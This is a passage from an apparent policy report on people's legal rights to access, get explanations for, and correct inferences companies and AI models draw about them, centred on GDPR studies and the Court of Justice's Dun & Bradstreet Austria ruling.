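Participants most wanted the data that companies were less likely to return. On 15 occasions, they said they wanted to learn what a company had inferred, and they fully achieved this goal only once. One woman had received pregnancy-related advertisements and did not know why. Others dropped requests to Netflix and the supermarket Morrisons because their data was mixed with other household members' data. The group was small. The researchers also gave participants templates and advice, so people acting alone might do worse.

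Large platforms often answer requests for personal data with a standard download, whose contents vary by platform. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, found that TikTok and Instagram include lists of inferred interests in their downloads, but YouTube does not. None of the three shows which criteria advertisers used to target the person. The researchers checked the viewing histories in the downloads against records of what their automated accounts had watched. They could not check the lists of interests this way, because only the company knows everything it has inferred.

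Requesting access to one's data sometimes exposes errors. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) examined two people's data from seven services. LinkedIn's files included details it had inferred, such as gender or date of birth. Amazon's shopping profile for the male user contained the word "female".

None of these tests covered a general-purpose chatbot. A chatbot may infer a trait while writing a reply without storing it, in which case a user who requested her data would receive her messages but no record of the inference. All three tests concerned European law. Brazil and Nigeria also give people a right of access, but no comparable test from either country seems to exist.

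### Getting an explanation

A person cannot tell from a false score why she received it. In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how it had assessed her, the company said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit. According to the Vienna court hearing her case, the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

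The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", in terms she could understand. A formula or a list of every step would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with a different address. If the two results really differed, the company also had to explain why.

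This kind of explanation could work for language models. A company that labelled a user Muslim could remove her questions about Ramadan, run the model again and tell her whether the label changed. Asking the model for its reasons would be less reliable, because the reasons it gives may not be what led to the label. But the right covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so most advertisements would fall outside it.

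The Court did not adopt an expert's proposal that CK also receive other people's scores so that she could check the explanation. A regulator or court decides how much of any disputed data she may see, so she may have to rely on an official to find out whether the explanation is true.

The judgment also repeated a 2024 ruling that makes part of Wachter and Mittelstadt's complaint about notice out of date. Under that ruling, a company that generates personal data itself must follow the GDPR's rules for data not obtained from the person, which normally require the company to inform them. But it still only has to name the category of data, not the score.

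### Correcting a false inference

Lawyers disagree about whether the right to correction covers inferences. Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, conclude from the GDPR's wording that it does not, although the rights to erasure and objection do. The Court in Nowak was less strict, but it mainly let people correct the record of an assessment, not the assessor's opinion. Darapaneni and colleagues think India's coming rule may suit inferences better, because it requires a company to keep data accurate if the company is likely to use it in a decision, wherever the data came from.

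Even where the law lets people correct an inference, doing so may require them to disclose the truth. If software labels a woman engineer male, she can ask the company to change the label to female, but the company then has a fact she has confirmed instead of a false guess. In the burden formula, she exchanges *m*, the harm of being misread, for *e*, the harm of exposure, so the correction helps her only if *e* is smaller than *m*.

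Denying a label can reveal a lot. About 80% of Indians are Hindu and 14% are Muslim. If an Indian user tells a company only that she is not Hindu, the probability that she is Muslim rises from 14% to 70% (0.14 / 0.20), based on those figures alone. If the company recognises only two sexes, a user who denies being male leaves female as the only option.

Correcting a wrong inference can require people to disclose more personal data. When OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, adults it had misclassified as minors could regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

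Deleting an inferred label or objecting to direct marketing is safer because the user doesn't have to say whether the label is true. But if she leaves her old messages in place, the software may infer the same label again. *Reflective* controls like those Monteiro and colleagues suggest would let users reject an inference before the company reuses it, though the company would have to keep a record of the rejection.

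*Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016) instead proposed a "cloaking device" that would let users hide Facebook likes, and found that a user needed to hide only a small share of her likes to block an inference. This may not work as well for chats. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model guessed gender almost as accurately from the first 5% of a person's history as from all of it, which suggests that the clues recur throughout. Hiding a few messages would probably leave enough clues for the model to guess correctly.

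Some people are better off not correcting a false label. For example, a gay man in Egypt has good reason not to correct software that labels him as straight. A company that asked users to confirm their profiles to keep its data accurate would put him in a worse position.

### When the company refuses

A user who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to a regulator or go to court. CK complained to Austria's data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its reasoning. The company appealed, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled that it had broken the law. That decision was final, but the city of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it. The city said the company had already told her enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

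CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert and in 2022 referred the case to the Court of Justice, which paused it to wait for the SCHUFA judgment. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won a final ruling, and the Vienna court then had to apply that answer. The dispute was only about the explanation, so even a complete win would not by itself have got her the phone contract.
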